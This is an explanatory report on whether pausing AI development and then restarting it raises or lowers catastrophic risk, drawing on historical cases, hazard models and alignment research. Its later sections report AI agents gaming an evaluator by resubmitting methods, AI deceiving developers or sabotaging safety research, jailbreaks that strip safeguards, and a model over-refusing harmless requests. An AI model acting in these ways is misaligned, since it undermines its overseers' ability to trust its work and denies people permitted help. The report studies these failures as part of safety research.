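People also knew what kind of failure to expect: wrong ages, expired cards, misordered records and programs that stopped. They didn't know how many systems contained the fault or how failures would affect one another. Companies and governments searched their software, repaired or replaced it, and wrote plans for working without it. The US Department of Commerce estimated American spending at around $100 billion. In 1998 Congress gave firms some protection from lawsuits over what they told one another about their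 readiness.

Engineers' most useful step was to set a clock forward and watch what happened. In the spring of 1999, Wall Street firms jointly rehearsed the last trading days of December and the first of January. They could see how their systems handled the date change months early and repeat the test until the systems passed.

Nobody had to decide whether the world was ready for the Y2K bug, because the date would arrive regardless. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. The United States temporarily could not process data from some spy satellites, and officials traced the fault to a repair meant to prevent the bug. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

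People still disagree about whether all this work was needed. Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, note that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and fared about as well, as did many small businesses that had done nothing. They conclude that it would often have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. Defenders of the work answer that latecomers depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed, and that engineers' tests found many real faults that would have caused trouble on the day.

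The Y2K faults were real, and in banking or electricity it would have been reckless to wait for them to appear. But countries that prepared less also came through well, which suggests that a fair amount of the spending went on preventing failures that would have been easy to fix afterwards. It also means that the quiet New Year doesn't prove preparation on this scale was necessary.

The Y2K case was more favourable to preparation than an AI restart would be. Computer development had not been halted, and computers did not become more capable at midnight. Rivals gained nothing by reaching the date first and had good reason to help one another, since a bank gains little from working systems if the other banks can't settle payments. Most errors stayed local and could be corrected within days. Most importantly, engineers could rehearse the date change on the actual systems, whereas a regulator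 waiting for a pause to end can't test models that don't exist yet.

### The halt to recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying a tumour virus or new antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

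The letter called for an international meeting, which gave the halt a point of review without fixing an end date. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They knew fairly well which experiments researchers wanted to do, but not how likely any of them was to cause disease, and they had almost no data to estimate this.

They agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, controlled air flow and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous remained off limits. In this report's terms, the restart went through a series of gates. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed rules for the research it funded.

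Preparation continued after the halt ended. The weakened bacteria the plan relied on were harder to make than many at Asilomar had expected, and some experiments had to wait for them. Researchers also tested the central fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The results were reassuring, and from the late 1970s the authorities relaxed the rules step by step. Heninger notes that regulation still stayed stricter than before the halt, which is one of his reasons for doubting that bans end all at once.

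Rivalry led some researchers to break the rules and others to work around them, even though the field was small and most of its members knew one another. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco who were trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before it had been approved, then destroyed the material and started again. A Harvard group took its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a new company, used synthetic DNA, which the federal rules did not cover, and produced human insulin in 1978.

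No known epidemic or serious illness has come from this research, but that is weaker evidence for the precautions than it looks, because most of the experiments were probably much safer than people had feared. The same restart might have gone badly if the danger had been real and the weakened bacteria had failed as a safeguard.

Techniques also did not improve enough during the halt to make the experiments of March 1975 fundamentally different from those proposed the previous summer. The halt lasted about seven months, longer than the few weeks for which OpenAI paused its biggest training run in 2026 but much shorter than the pauses that worry critics. Scientists could begin with harmless genes and correct their estimates as they went. However, an escaped organism that could reproduce would have been very hard to contain, which makes this case closer to the worst fears about AI than the computer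 bug is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators soon suspected flight software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing began working on a fix, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to the fault.

In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA also estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators knew the kind of failure to expect and roughly how often, but they acted as though they had more time than they did. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of a warning that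 did not lead to adequate preparation.

Countries around the world grounded the aircraft within days, this time with no date for its return. Boeing repeatedly predicted that flights would resume soon, and the FAA's head eventually objected publicly that the company's schedule was unrealistic. Boeing's chief executive lost his job that December.

The delay turned out to be useful. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found a different weakness, in the flight-control computer, and Boeing had to redesign how the aircraft used its two computers. Reviewers later raised concerns about wiring. A restart on the date Boeing first hoped for would have come before either problem was dealt with.

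The FAA allowed the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. The revised software compared two sensors, acted only once for each event and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling on the controls. Airlines had to train their pilots in simulators and check every aircraft. European regulators did their own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until 2023.

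Boeing had also built up something like an overhang. It kept making the 737 MAX for most of 2019 and had about 450 in storage when the ban on flying it ended. They did not all enter service at once, because the FAA inspected new aircraft individually and airlines could take only so many at a time.

Twenty months of intense scrutiny corrected the software failure that everyone was looking for, but did not make Boeing's factories reliable. Investigators have not blamed the corrected software for any later crash. In April 2021, however, airlines took around 100 MAX aircraft out of service because a manufacturing change had introduced an electrical problem. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight over Oregon because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, and the FAA again grounded similar aircraft until they had been inspected.

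The grounding differs from an AI pause in that the MAX came back less powerful, at least in the part that had caused the crashes. Airbus competed for the same customers throughout, but its sales could not make an unsafe MAX legal to fly. Engineers had wreckage, flight recordings and simulators to reproduce the fault, and regulators could ground the fleet again when something else went wrong. Regulators also only had to assess an aircraft whose abilities they already understood. After an AI pause, the regulator would be approving a model that no one had yet operated, and stolen or released copies could not be withdrawn.

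## How the speed of the jump affects the risk

Moving quickly through a range of capability can raise the total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on where the risk comes from. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished risks that build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state from risks that come in a single spike around one event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the risk of an asteroid strike as an example of the first kind and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of the second.

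State hazard is the risk of catastrophe per month from having AI models of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the risk of catastrophe from moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. A fast climb after a pause shortens the time people spend with each generation of models, so it reduces the total risk from state hazard during the climb. The speed makes the climb more dangerous only if it increases the step hazard by more than this reduction.

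### Adding up the risk

Gan puts both hazards into his model of a single laboratory, where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 (fully automated software engineering) to 1 (AI that outperforms top human experts). The state hazard at that level is h(F), and the step hazard per unit of capability gained is k(F). Multiplying k(F) by the speed, in units of capability per month, gives the step hazard per month.

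S is safety knowledge, the accumulated methods for aligning, understanding and testing models. The factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards by the same proportion. Each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in S halves the risk.

The monthly risks add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a risk of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent, slightly less than 12 because the catastrophe can happen only once. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = 1.386.

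Gan uses 75 per cent as the risk of going from 0 to 1 in capability at full speed, which takes 18 months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, when the lab covers the upper half of the capability range. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard are equal at every point on the full-speed path.

The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of such a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain. Gan notes that other people's estimates of the danger are much lower. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent.

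His own paper is a single-author working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and he says he checked all of its output. The equations are easy enough to follow and test by hand, but the numerical results are only the consequences of one set of guesses.

### A pause that teaches nothing

To isolate the effect of speed, Gan supposes that safety research produces no knowledge, so S stays at zero. The lab's computing power still grows during the pause. If it didn't, the pause would only add months of state hazard and couldn't help.

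If the lab pauses for 12 months at the start, it keeps using its initial model during that time. That model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard.

By the restart, computing power has quadrupled and the lab does research twice as fast. This advantage shrinks as the lab climbs, because without the pause it would also have had more computing power by the time it reached the higher levels. If the lab would originally have reached a level in month t, it now spends less time there by a fraction of

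1 / (1 + 2^(t/12)).

This is a half at the bottom of the range and about a quarter at the top. The whole climb takes about 11 months instead of 18.

Crossing faster reduces the time the lab spends with much more dangerous models, which avoids 0.201 of cumulative hazard, or about 29 per cent of all the state hazard on the original path. The step hazard doesn't change, because the lab covers the same distance.

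| Effect of a 12-month pause at the start | Change in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|
| Twelve more months with the initial model | +0.0282 |
| Less time with each later model | −0.201 |
| Step hazard | 0 |
| Total | −0.173 |

The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75 to just over 70 per cent. So in this scenario, a year's pause in which nobody learns anything improves safety because of the catch-up that follows, which is the opposite of what critics of pauses expect.

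A lab that pauses later must wait with a more dangerous model. By month 12.8, the current model's state hazard is nearly ten times what it was at the start, and a year of waiting adds as much risk as the faster climb removes. A pause that starts after that raises the probability of catastrophe. When Gan reworks the scenario with a 36-month takeoff, the early pause still lowers that probability, but by only 2.30 points, and the break-even date moves to month 30.

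The result also depends on state hazard rising with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to have in use, the pause would raise the risk, because the lab would reach the end of the range about five months later and would be exposed for longer. The pause helps when the lab spends less time at dangerous levels of capability and more at a relatively safe one.

This is also why an early pause does better here than a steady slowdown. Gan simulates a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of the lab's computing power, so the lab takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research has no effect, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

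### The assumption behind the result

The zero in the table for step hazard comes from the assumption in Gan's formula that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A lab that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month, but for half as many months, so the total stays the same.

Economists have assumed before that speed doesn't affect the risk. In Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technological progress, every new technology carries some chance of disaster, and that chance doesn't depend on how quickly the technologies arrive. The total risk therefore depends only on the number of new technologies.

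The assumption strangely implies that the most abrupt jump possible would be far safer than an 18-month climb, even if safety research produced nothing. If Gan's lab paused for a year and then jumped instantly from 0 to 1, it would spend no time at the levels in between and would avoid all of their state hazard. By his equations, the probability of catastrophe would be about 51 per cent instead of 75.

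A model in which the sharpest jump is the safest can't settle whether sharp jumps are dangerous, because it excludes the main reason to think they are. Gan acknowledges this, warning that faster catch-up after a pause could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, which he identifies as the worry about overhang.

His catch-up is also gentle. The lab makes up about seven of the twelve lost months over an 11-month climb and never goes more than twice as fast as it would have gone at the same level of capability. The three-month climb after a 24-month pause is much more severe, since full catch-up would mean going nine times as fast as the old pace.

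### If risk rises faster than speed

Gan takes this warning from the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, citing a January 2026 version of their paper. An earlier version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), already contains the mathematics. The paper concerns technology as a whole over the very long run, but the same reasoning applies to a rise in AI capabilities after a pause.

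Suppose step hazard per month rises as speed to the power n. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner write ζ for this exponent.) A lab that crosses a fixed gap in capability m times faster faces m^n times the step hazard each month, for 1/m as many months. Its total step risk is therefore

m^n × 1/m = m^(n−1)

times what it would have been at the old speed. If n = 1, this is Jones's roulette, and speed makes no difference. If n is less than 1, going faster lowers the step risk. If n = 2, crossing the gap ten times faster makes the step risk ten times as large.

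There are reasons to expect each of these. One precaution can sometimes protect against several risks at once, which would push n below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for early signs of a pandemic, which works equally well however many dangerous biological experiments are under way. Safety equipment that every laboratory must have would not lower n in this way.

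With AI, there are more reasons to expect an exponent above 1. A company has a limited number of people who can test a model and understand the results, and in a fast climb they have less time for each model. A flaw in one model can pass into its successor before anyone finds it, especially if the first model helps train the second. Several new abilities may also arrive together and combine in ways that nobody would have had to deal with if the abilities had come one at a time.

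A modest exponent is enough to reverse Gan's result. If his formula is changed so that hazard matches the original at the full-speed pace and rises as speed to the power n above that pace, the early pause stops lowering the risk once n passes about 1.6. At n = 2, the pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to nearly 78 per cent. Gan does not make this calculation. The break-even exponent depends on his equal split between state and step hazard, but not on the 75 per cent, since scaling all the hazards down together doesn't change the balance between them.

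Even with an exponent above 1, slower isn't always safer. When n = 2 and S is held fixed, the risk of crossing a given stretch is lowest at the speed where state and step hazard per month are equal. Going faster adds more step hazard than it removes in state hazard, and going slower adds more state hazard than it removes in step hazard. Gan assumes an equal split, so his full-speed path would already be at the best speed, and doubling or halving that speed would raise the risk of each stretch by a quarter. This result follows from how he set up the scenario and isn't an estimate of the real best speed, but it shows that one can exist. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

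Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper also contains an argument that faster progress can be safer even when n is above 1. People may respond to a higher risk by giving up more of their consumption for safety. If they do this optimally, faster progress lowers the risk for any n below

1 + β/(γ − 1),

where β measures how strongly such sacrifices reduce the hazard and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both equal 2, for example, n would have to exceed 3 before a brief acceleration raised the risk.

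This is a serious objection to treating every fast climb as dangerous, but it applies only if society is already making sacrifices for safety when the acceleration comes, and if the response protects against many new technologies at the same time, as wastewater monitoring does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of how growth affects this kind of risk. The planner in their model also sees the acceleration and adjusts immediately. A government that first learned of a jump from its effects could not do that, so the more generous limit on n applies mainly when people foresee the jump.

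They also point out that never advancing again is the safest course if all of the danger comes from new technologies. A pause with an end date doesn't have this advantage, because developers still reach the dangerous levels afterwards. The pause changes only when they reach those levels, how fast they cross them, and what they know by then.

### How much safety knowledge would make up for the speed

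Safety knowledge can offset the extra step risk of a fast climb. Since it multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), cancelling a factor of m^(n−1) takes additional knowledge of

S = (n − 1) × ln m.

If capability climbs at ten times the old pace and n = 2, the extra knowledge needed is ln 10, or about 2.3, which amounts to halving the risk 3.3 times.

Gan's fitted figures turn this into time. In his scenario, a month of ordinary safety work, with 5 per cent of the lab's computing power, adds 0.086 to S and so removes 8.3 per cent of all later risk. At that rate, the lab needs about 27 months to gain 2.3. With all of its computing power on safety, it adds 0.236 a month and needs just under ten. (Twenty times the computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns.)

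| Speed of the climb, compared with the old pace | Step risk if n = 2 | Extra S needed | Months of ordinary safety work | Months with all computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 0.7 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 5 times | 5 times | 1.6 | 19 | 6.8 |
| 9 times | 9 times | 2.2 | 26 | 9.3 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.3 | 27 | 9.8 |

This illustration is based on Gan's model but is not one of his results. The row for five times the old pace corresponds to making up half of a 24-month pause in three months, and the row for nine times corresponds to making up all of it. The knowledge and the time needed halve if n is 1.5 and double if n is 3.

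Gan derived the learning rate behind these months from a guess rather than from measurements. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of strict risk assessments could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to around 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause with computing power held constant, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the guess to be right. If research is half as productive, every period in the table doubles. The table is also based on the assumption that what researchers learn from existing models still protects against stronger ones.

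Ordinary safety work during the pause is not enough, even when the pause seems long enough for it. Suppose a lab pauses for 24 months and catches up fully in the next three. It reaches the final capability level at month 27, when it would have reached it without a pause. If its safety research has continued at the usual rate throughout, it knows no more at that point than it would have anyway, and its capabilities have risen nine times as fast during the catch-up. The pause gives the lab extra safety knowledge at the lower capability levels, but that advantage is gone by the final level.

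The additional protection has to come from more safety work. Gan's lab normally uses half of its computing power for capability research. If the lab moved that half to safety throughout the pause, it would learn 2.16 times as fast as usual. Over 24 months, this would add 2.4 to S beyond the usual amount, slightly more than the 2.2 it needs for a climb at nine times the old pace.

A 12-month pause does worse in this comparison. Catching up fully in three months would mean progress at five times the old pace, which would require 1.6 in extra knowledge, while a year of the same intensified research would add only 1.2. Extra knowledge grows in proportion to the length of the pause, but the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the speed, which rises much more slowly. So if research stays productive, a longer pause can leave a lab better protected against the jump that follows, even though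 the jump is faster. This wouldn't hold if researchers soon ran out of useful things to learn from the old models.

### Speed also leaves less time to learn

A lab also learns about safety during the climb, and a faster climb gives it less time to do so. The calculations so far leave this out because they treat speed and safety knowledge as separate. Once it is included, a faster climb is riskier even when step hazard is exactly proportional to speed.

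After a 12-month pause, Gan's lab can either use its extra computing power to catch up or retrace its original 18-month path. Catching up gets it to the end of that path almost seven months sooner. At the fitted rate, seven months of ordinary safety work would cut the hazard of the final models by about 44 per cent. In one of Gan's simulations, a lab that moves its research computing power into safety for a year and then retraces the original path ends with a 15 per cent probability of catastrophe. If the lab instead returns to its usual research share after a similar pause, the probability is 20 per cent. The second pause also begins six weeks later, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

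Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an extreme version of the problem, in which each new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, while safety measures improve at a fixed rate over time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly enough, civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows faster than a certain rate, the danger grows faster than the protection and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Their model of this case has no step hazard, so the harm comes entirely from reaching dangerous levels before the protection is ready.

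Catching up leaves less time with dangerous models, which lowers the risk if nobody is learning from that time but may raise it if they are. In Gan's scenario, learning has by far the larger effect. The pause in which nobody learns anything lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than five percentage points, while the year-long pause that moves research computing power into safety lowers it by about 55. Even if safety research is only a quarter as productive, that year-long pause still lowers the probability by about 21 points when it starts at the best time.

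### Where foresight comes in

Gan's formula includes capability, speed and safety knowledge, but has no term for whether anyone expected the jump. Two labs with the same safety knowledge that move through the same capability levels at the same speed therefore face the same risk, even if one restarted on a date fixed by law two years earlier and the other took everyone by surprise. In this model, foresight lowers the risk only if it leads people to learn more about safety beforehand or to choose a safer speed.

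Forecasting the kind of ability a new model will have can help reduce step hazard, because testers then know what to look for. The benefit comes from the tests and safeguards they go on to develop, which already count as part of S. The forecast therefore doesn't reduce step hazard directly, even if that hazard comes from not knowing the new model's properties.

A known date makes it easier to build up S, because the lab can commit computing power to safety for the whole pause rather than only in the last few weeks. If a lab expects to climb ten times as fast as before and has only three months' warning, putting all of its computing power into safety adds about 0.7 to S, less than a third of the 2.3 it needs when n = 2. With ten months' warning, it can add the full 2.3.

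Foresight also makes it possible to slow the jump, which may be the easier remedy. If the lab spreads full catch-up after a 24-month pause over 12 months instead of three, it moves at three times the old pace instead of nine. With n = 2, it then needs an extra 1.1 in safety knowledge, half as much as before, and has nine more months to learn. After a two-year pause, the lab could retrace its original path with about 3 per cent of its computing power, so it can slow down without leaving its chips idle. A regulator that knows the restart date can write a limit on the pace into the rules before the lab starts using its new chips.

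Choosing a speed in advance is harder than it sounds, though. Gan simulates a rule that lets a lab advance only as fast as it can while keeping the risk below a fixed monthly ceiling. If safety research is a quarter as productive as he assumes, the lab has to slow down so much that it spends years with dangerous models, and the probability of catastrophe ends up about 20 points higher than at full speed. The monthly risk is lower, but it lasts too long. (Gan rescales the hazards in this test so that going at full speed still carries a 75 per cent risk.)

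Sources also disagree about which part of the climb in capability to slow. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when going too fast is more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research. Gan finds that a pause in which people learn nothing does harm after month 12.8, which seems to favor slowing earlier. Learning during the pause resolves much of this conflict. At Gan's fitted rate, ordinary safety work makes an extra month worth its risk until about month 16, provided the lab then resumes at its original pace. By then, the current model is dangerous enough that waiting adds more risk than it removes, unless the stronger models make research much more productive than he assumes.

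### Finding out how risk depends on speed

Much of the argument about speed depends on the value of n, and nobody in this debate has a good estimate of it. Gan sets it at 1, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the consequences of values above, below and equal to 1. Any estimate has to come from smaller failures, because we can't accept even one catastrophe.

Companies could count the serious faults that appear after each release, such as models escaping their restrictions or helping with attacks that their safeguards should have stopped, and compare periods of faster and slower progress. If capability advances twice as fast and the number of faults per step stays the same, n is about 1. If the number per step doubles, n is about 2.

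Epoch AI's index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, which offers a possible test. If the exponent is 2, each point gained after that should have brought nearly twice as many serious faults, all else equal. But the later models were also stronger and had far more users, and companies were looking harder for faults. Researchers would have to separate the effect of speed from these other changes.

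Companies need to detect a fairly small difference. If speed doubles, an exponent of 1.6, where Gan's early pause stops helping, would mean about 50 per cent more faults per step than an exponent of 1. With only a handful of serious incidents to count, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. So companies would probably also have to count near misses and faults they caught before release, which they rarely report consistently.

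Experiments could test parts of the question more directly. Researchers could plant faults in a set of models, give similar teams different amounts of time to examine them, and record how many faults each team missed. They could also have some teams examine several models at once while others examine the same models one at a time. This would show how much haste weakens testing, but not how it affects security, government or the behaviour of rivals.

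Even good evidence from ordinary changes of pace might not apply to a post-pause jump. Using a fixed exponent means assuming that risk rises smoothly with speed, but some safety work takes a minimum amount of time. If an essential test takes four weeks, developers can finish it before the next model arrives when models come every eight weeks or every six, but not when they come every week. Reassuring results from a doubling of speed could therefore lead people to greatly underestimate the danger of a ninefold increase.

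## How much safety work can be done before the stronger models exist

A restart date fixed years ahead is useful only if people can do safety work during the wait. Gan assumes in his calculations that they can, since in his main scenario a lesson learned on a weak model protects just as well against a strong one. Many critics of pauses reject that assumption, and if they are right, knowing the date helps very little.

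### The argument that a pause stalls safety research

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out the critics' case in 2023. People almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Belrose thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, depends on this trial and error as much as any other engineering does. A pause interrupts the process because researchers can test their ideas only on existing models. In 2023 that meant GPT-4 or weaker models, and she thought people could already align GPT-4 fairly well.

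Her evidence comes from the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, which she treats as a kind of accidental pause. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. In her view they produced very little of use and several misleading ideas, such as the picture of AI as a machine that rigidly maximises a fixed goal. She expects the same from a real pause, with plausible but false ideas becoming accepted because no experiment can refute them. The methods she thinks did work, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, came with the new models and made them more useful as well as safer. She therefore doubts that safety research can make good progress while capability research is paused.

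The rapid rise in capabilities after the pause then disrupts the feedback loop a second time, and Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from rapid rises like this.

Her argument doesn't depend on the jump being a surprise. Announcing the restart two years ahead doesn't give anyone a stronger model to study. Stein-Perlman's view that time is most valuable close to the dangerous level supports the same conclusion, though in his piece for AI Impacts he also distinguishes training a model from releasing it. Companies could get most of the research benefit by sharing strong unreleased models with safety researchers, but a pause forbids training those models.

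The years before 2020 are a weak guide to a pause now. Researchers then had no general-purpose models, whereas a pause today would leave them with the best models so far. These are also much better than the ones Belrose had in mind. On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about 35 points above GPT-4 Turbo. That gap is larger than the jump that would follow a two-year pause if capabilities fully caught up. Her general point still holds, because the model people are worried about is always more capable than those available when a pause begins.

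### The case for preparing first

Supporters of a pause answer that preparing to build something differs from learning while building it. People seldom prepare for long when they could just try, because trying is quicker. But if a single AI failure could be impossible to contain, they have a reason to prepare first. A long wait could also change which designs people attempt, as well as how well they repair them. People thinking ahead raised the worry that an AI might behave well in training and betray its developers later, so testers know to look for this even if it turns out to be rare.

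In one online exchange, a critic of long pauses compared AI control to the security of phones and game consoles. These devices use cryptography that nobody has broken to check that software is genuine, yet hackers regularly get in through mistakes in how engineers implemented it. The critic expects an AI control design to be similarly perfect on paper and to fail in ways nobody notices until they try it. Someone replied that cryptography doesn't make a phone secure by itself, but a phone without it would be far less secure, and people needed time to get good at designing it.

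Both can be right. During a pause, researchers might develop the safety equivalent of cryptography but still have to deal with implementation faults after the restart, when rapid capability gains leave the least time to fix them. The value of a pause therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from those faults.

The same exchange included a cleverer argument. If long preparation gives little advantage, then an AI that thinks very fast gains little from its own preparation and is less dangerous than people fear. If preparation gives a large advantage, people should do it too. This doesn't settle much, since a fast AI could also get its advantage by running many experiments.

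Supporters also say that researchers are far from finished with the models they have. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a study of how safety changes as models grow, includes findings that ten harmful training examples were enough to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that safety training often changes only the first few words or word fragments of a model's answer. Belrose would say that resistance to deliberate attack is separate from alignment, and that even well-meaning people can be manipulated. The distinction is fair, but if safety training changes only the first few words, researchers still have a lot to learn about why a model behaves well when nobody is attacking it.

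### Whether safety methods carry over to stronger models

Researchers can test part of this disagreement today by developing a safety method on a small model and then trying it on a larger one.

Some methods carry over well. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI companies should have to release small relatives of their large models, describes work on steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. Researchers found vectors on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger ones. Across seven behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and flattering the user, the translated vectors usually came within 5 to 10 per cent of the success of vectors made on the large model itself. (The paper is making a case for a policy, so it has reason to dwell on successes.)

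*EOPSA* (2026) reports similar success for a method that trains a model towards safe behaviour using its own outputs. The average safety score rose from 79.6 to 99.2 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, and from 74.0 to 99.7 per cent for one with 32 billion. Reasoning scores changed by less than a point. But the smaller model refused 6.6 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1.6 per cent.

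Other methods work less well as models get larger, and experiments on small models can miss this completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, with one that presents the training material in stages. The table shows the difference between their results on harmful requests unlike those in the training data.

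| Size of model | How much less often the staged method gave harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 1.6 percentage points |
| 4 billion | 13 points |
| 8 billion | 29 points |

The staged method gave harmful answers 2 to 8 per cent of the time at every size, so the gap grew because the standard method got worse as the models grew. A team that had only the smallest model would have seen almost no difference between the two and might well have kept the standard method because it was familiar. The experiment used a single training run for each case, but a 29-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

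*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and safety, and larger models tended to be easier to attack in most families of open models. *aiXamine* (2026) found that how a company trains its models for safety matters more than their size, but also that models below some minimum size may be unable to generalise safety principles. Testing a safety method on small models can therefore make it look either worse or better than it is.

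The evidence is also limited. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, most studies of this kind compare only two to five model sizes or mix unrelated model families, many stop at 70 billion parameters, and they measure safety in different ways. Where safety falls as models get larger, or falls and then rises, results from small models are a poor guide to how safe larger ones will be.

In all these experiments the larger model already existed, so researchers could check the result and correct it. During a pause they would have to choose a method without that check. They could still improve their odds by preferring methods whose results stay flat across all available model sizes, as the staged method's did, over methods that do best on the largest available model.

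### AI systems that do safety research

Existing models might also make the wait more productive by doing some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose models served as the researchers.

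For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and three to five benchmarks to improve it on. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results but could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

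For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held up when Chen and colleagues ran selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150 an hour, so researchers could run a very large number of attempts during a pause.

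By a common rule of thumb, developers get the most from their chips if model size grows with the square root of computing power. The sixteenfold growth in computing power over a two-year pause would then support a model about four times as large, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues tested. However, all of the larger models in that test were well behind the best models of 2026, so none had abilities that were new to the world.

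A second experiment is closer to a restart, because a weaker model had to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early model's score to 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

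The two models are two points apart on Epoch's index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. A full catch-up jump after two years would be 14 or 15 times as large. Developers might make it in steps, with each model helping to align a slightly stronger one. Fifteen rounds of 60 hours would take a little over five weeks, not counting the time needed to train and study each model. That would fit within even a three-month climb.

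A chain like this can fail without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes three ways automated safety research could go wrong. The AI might sabotage the work. People and AI might fail to find a solution and know they have failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI can spot, so developers go ahead, wrongly believing the next model is safe. Having more links in the chain, and less time at each, makes this third failure more likely.

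Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that public benchmarks already measure. They say the results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. If nobody has written a benchmark for a failure, an agent has nothing to optimise against. Some failures may also appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive the long further training on other tasks that models go through. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

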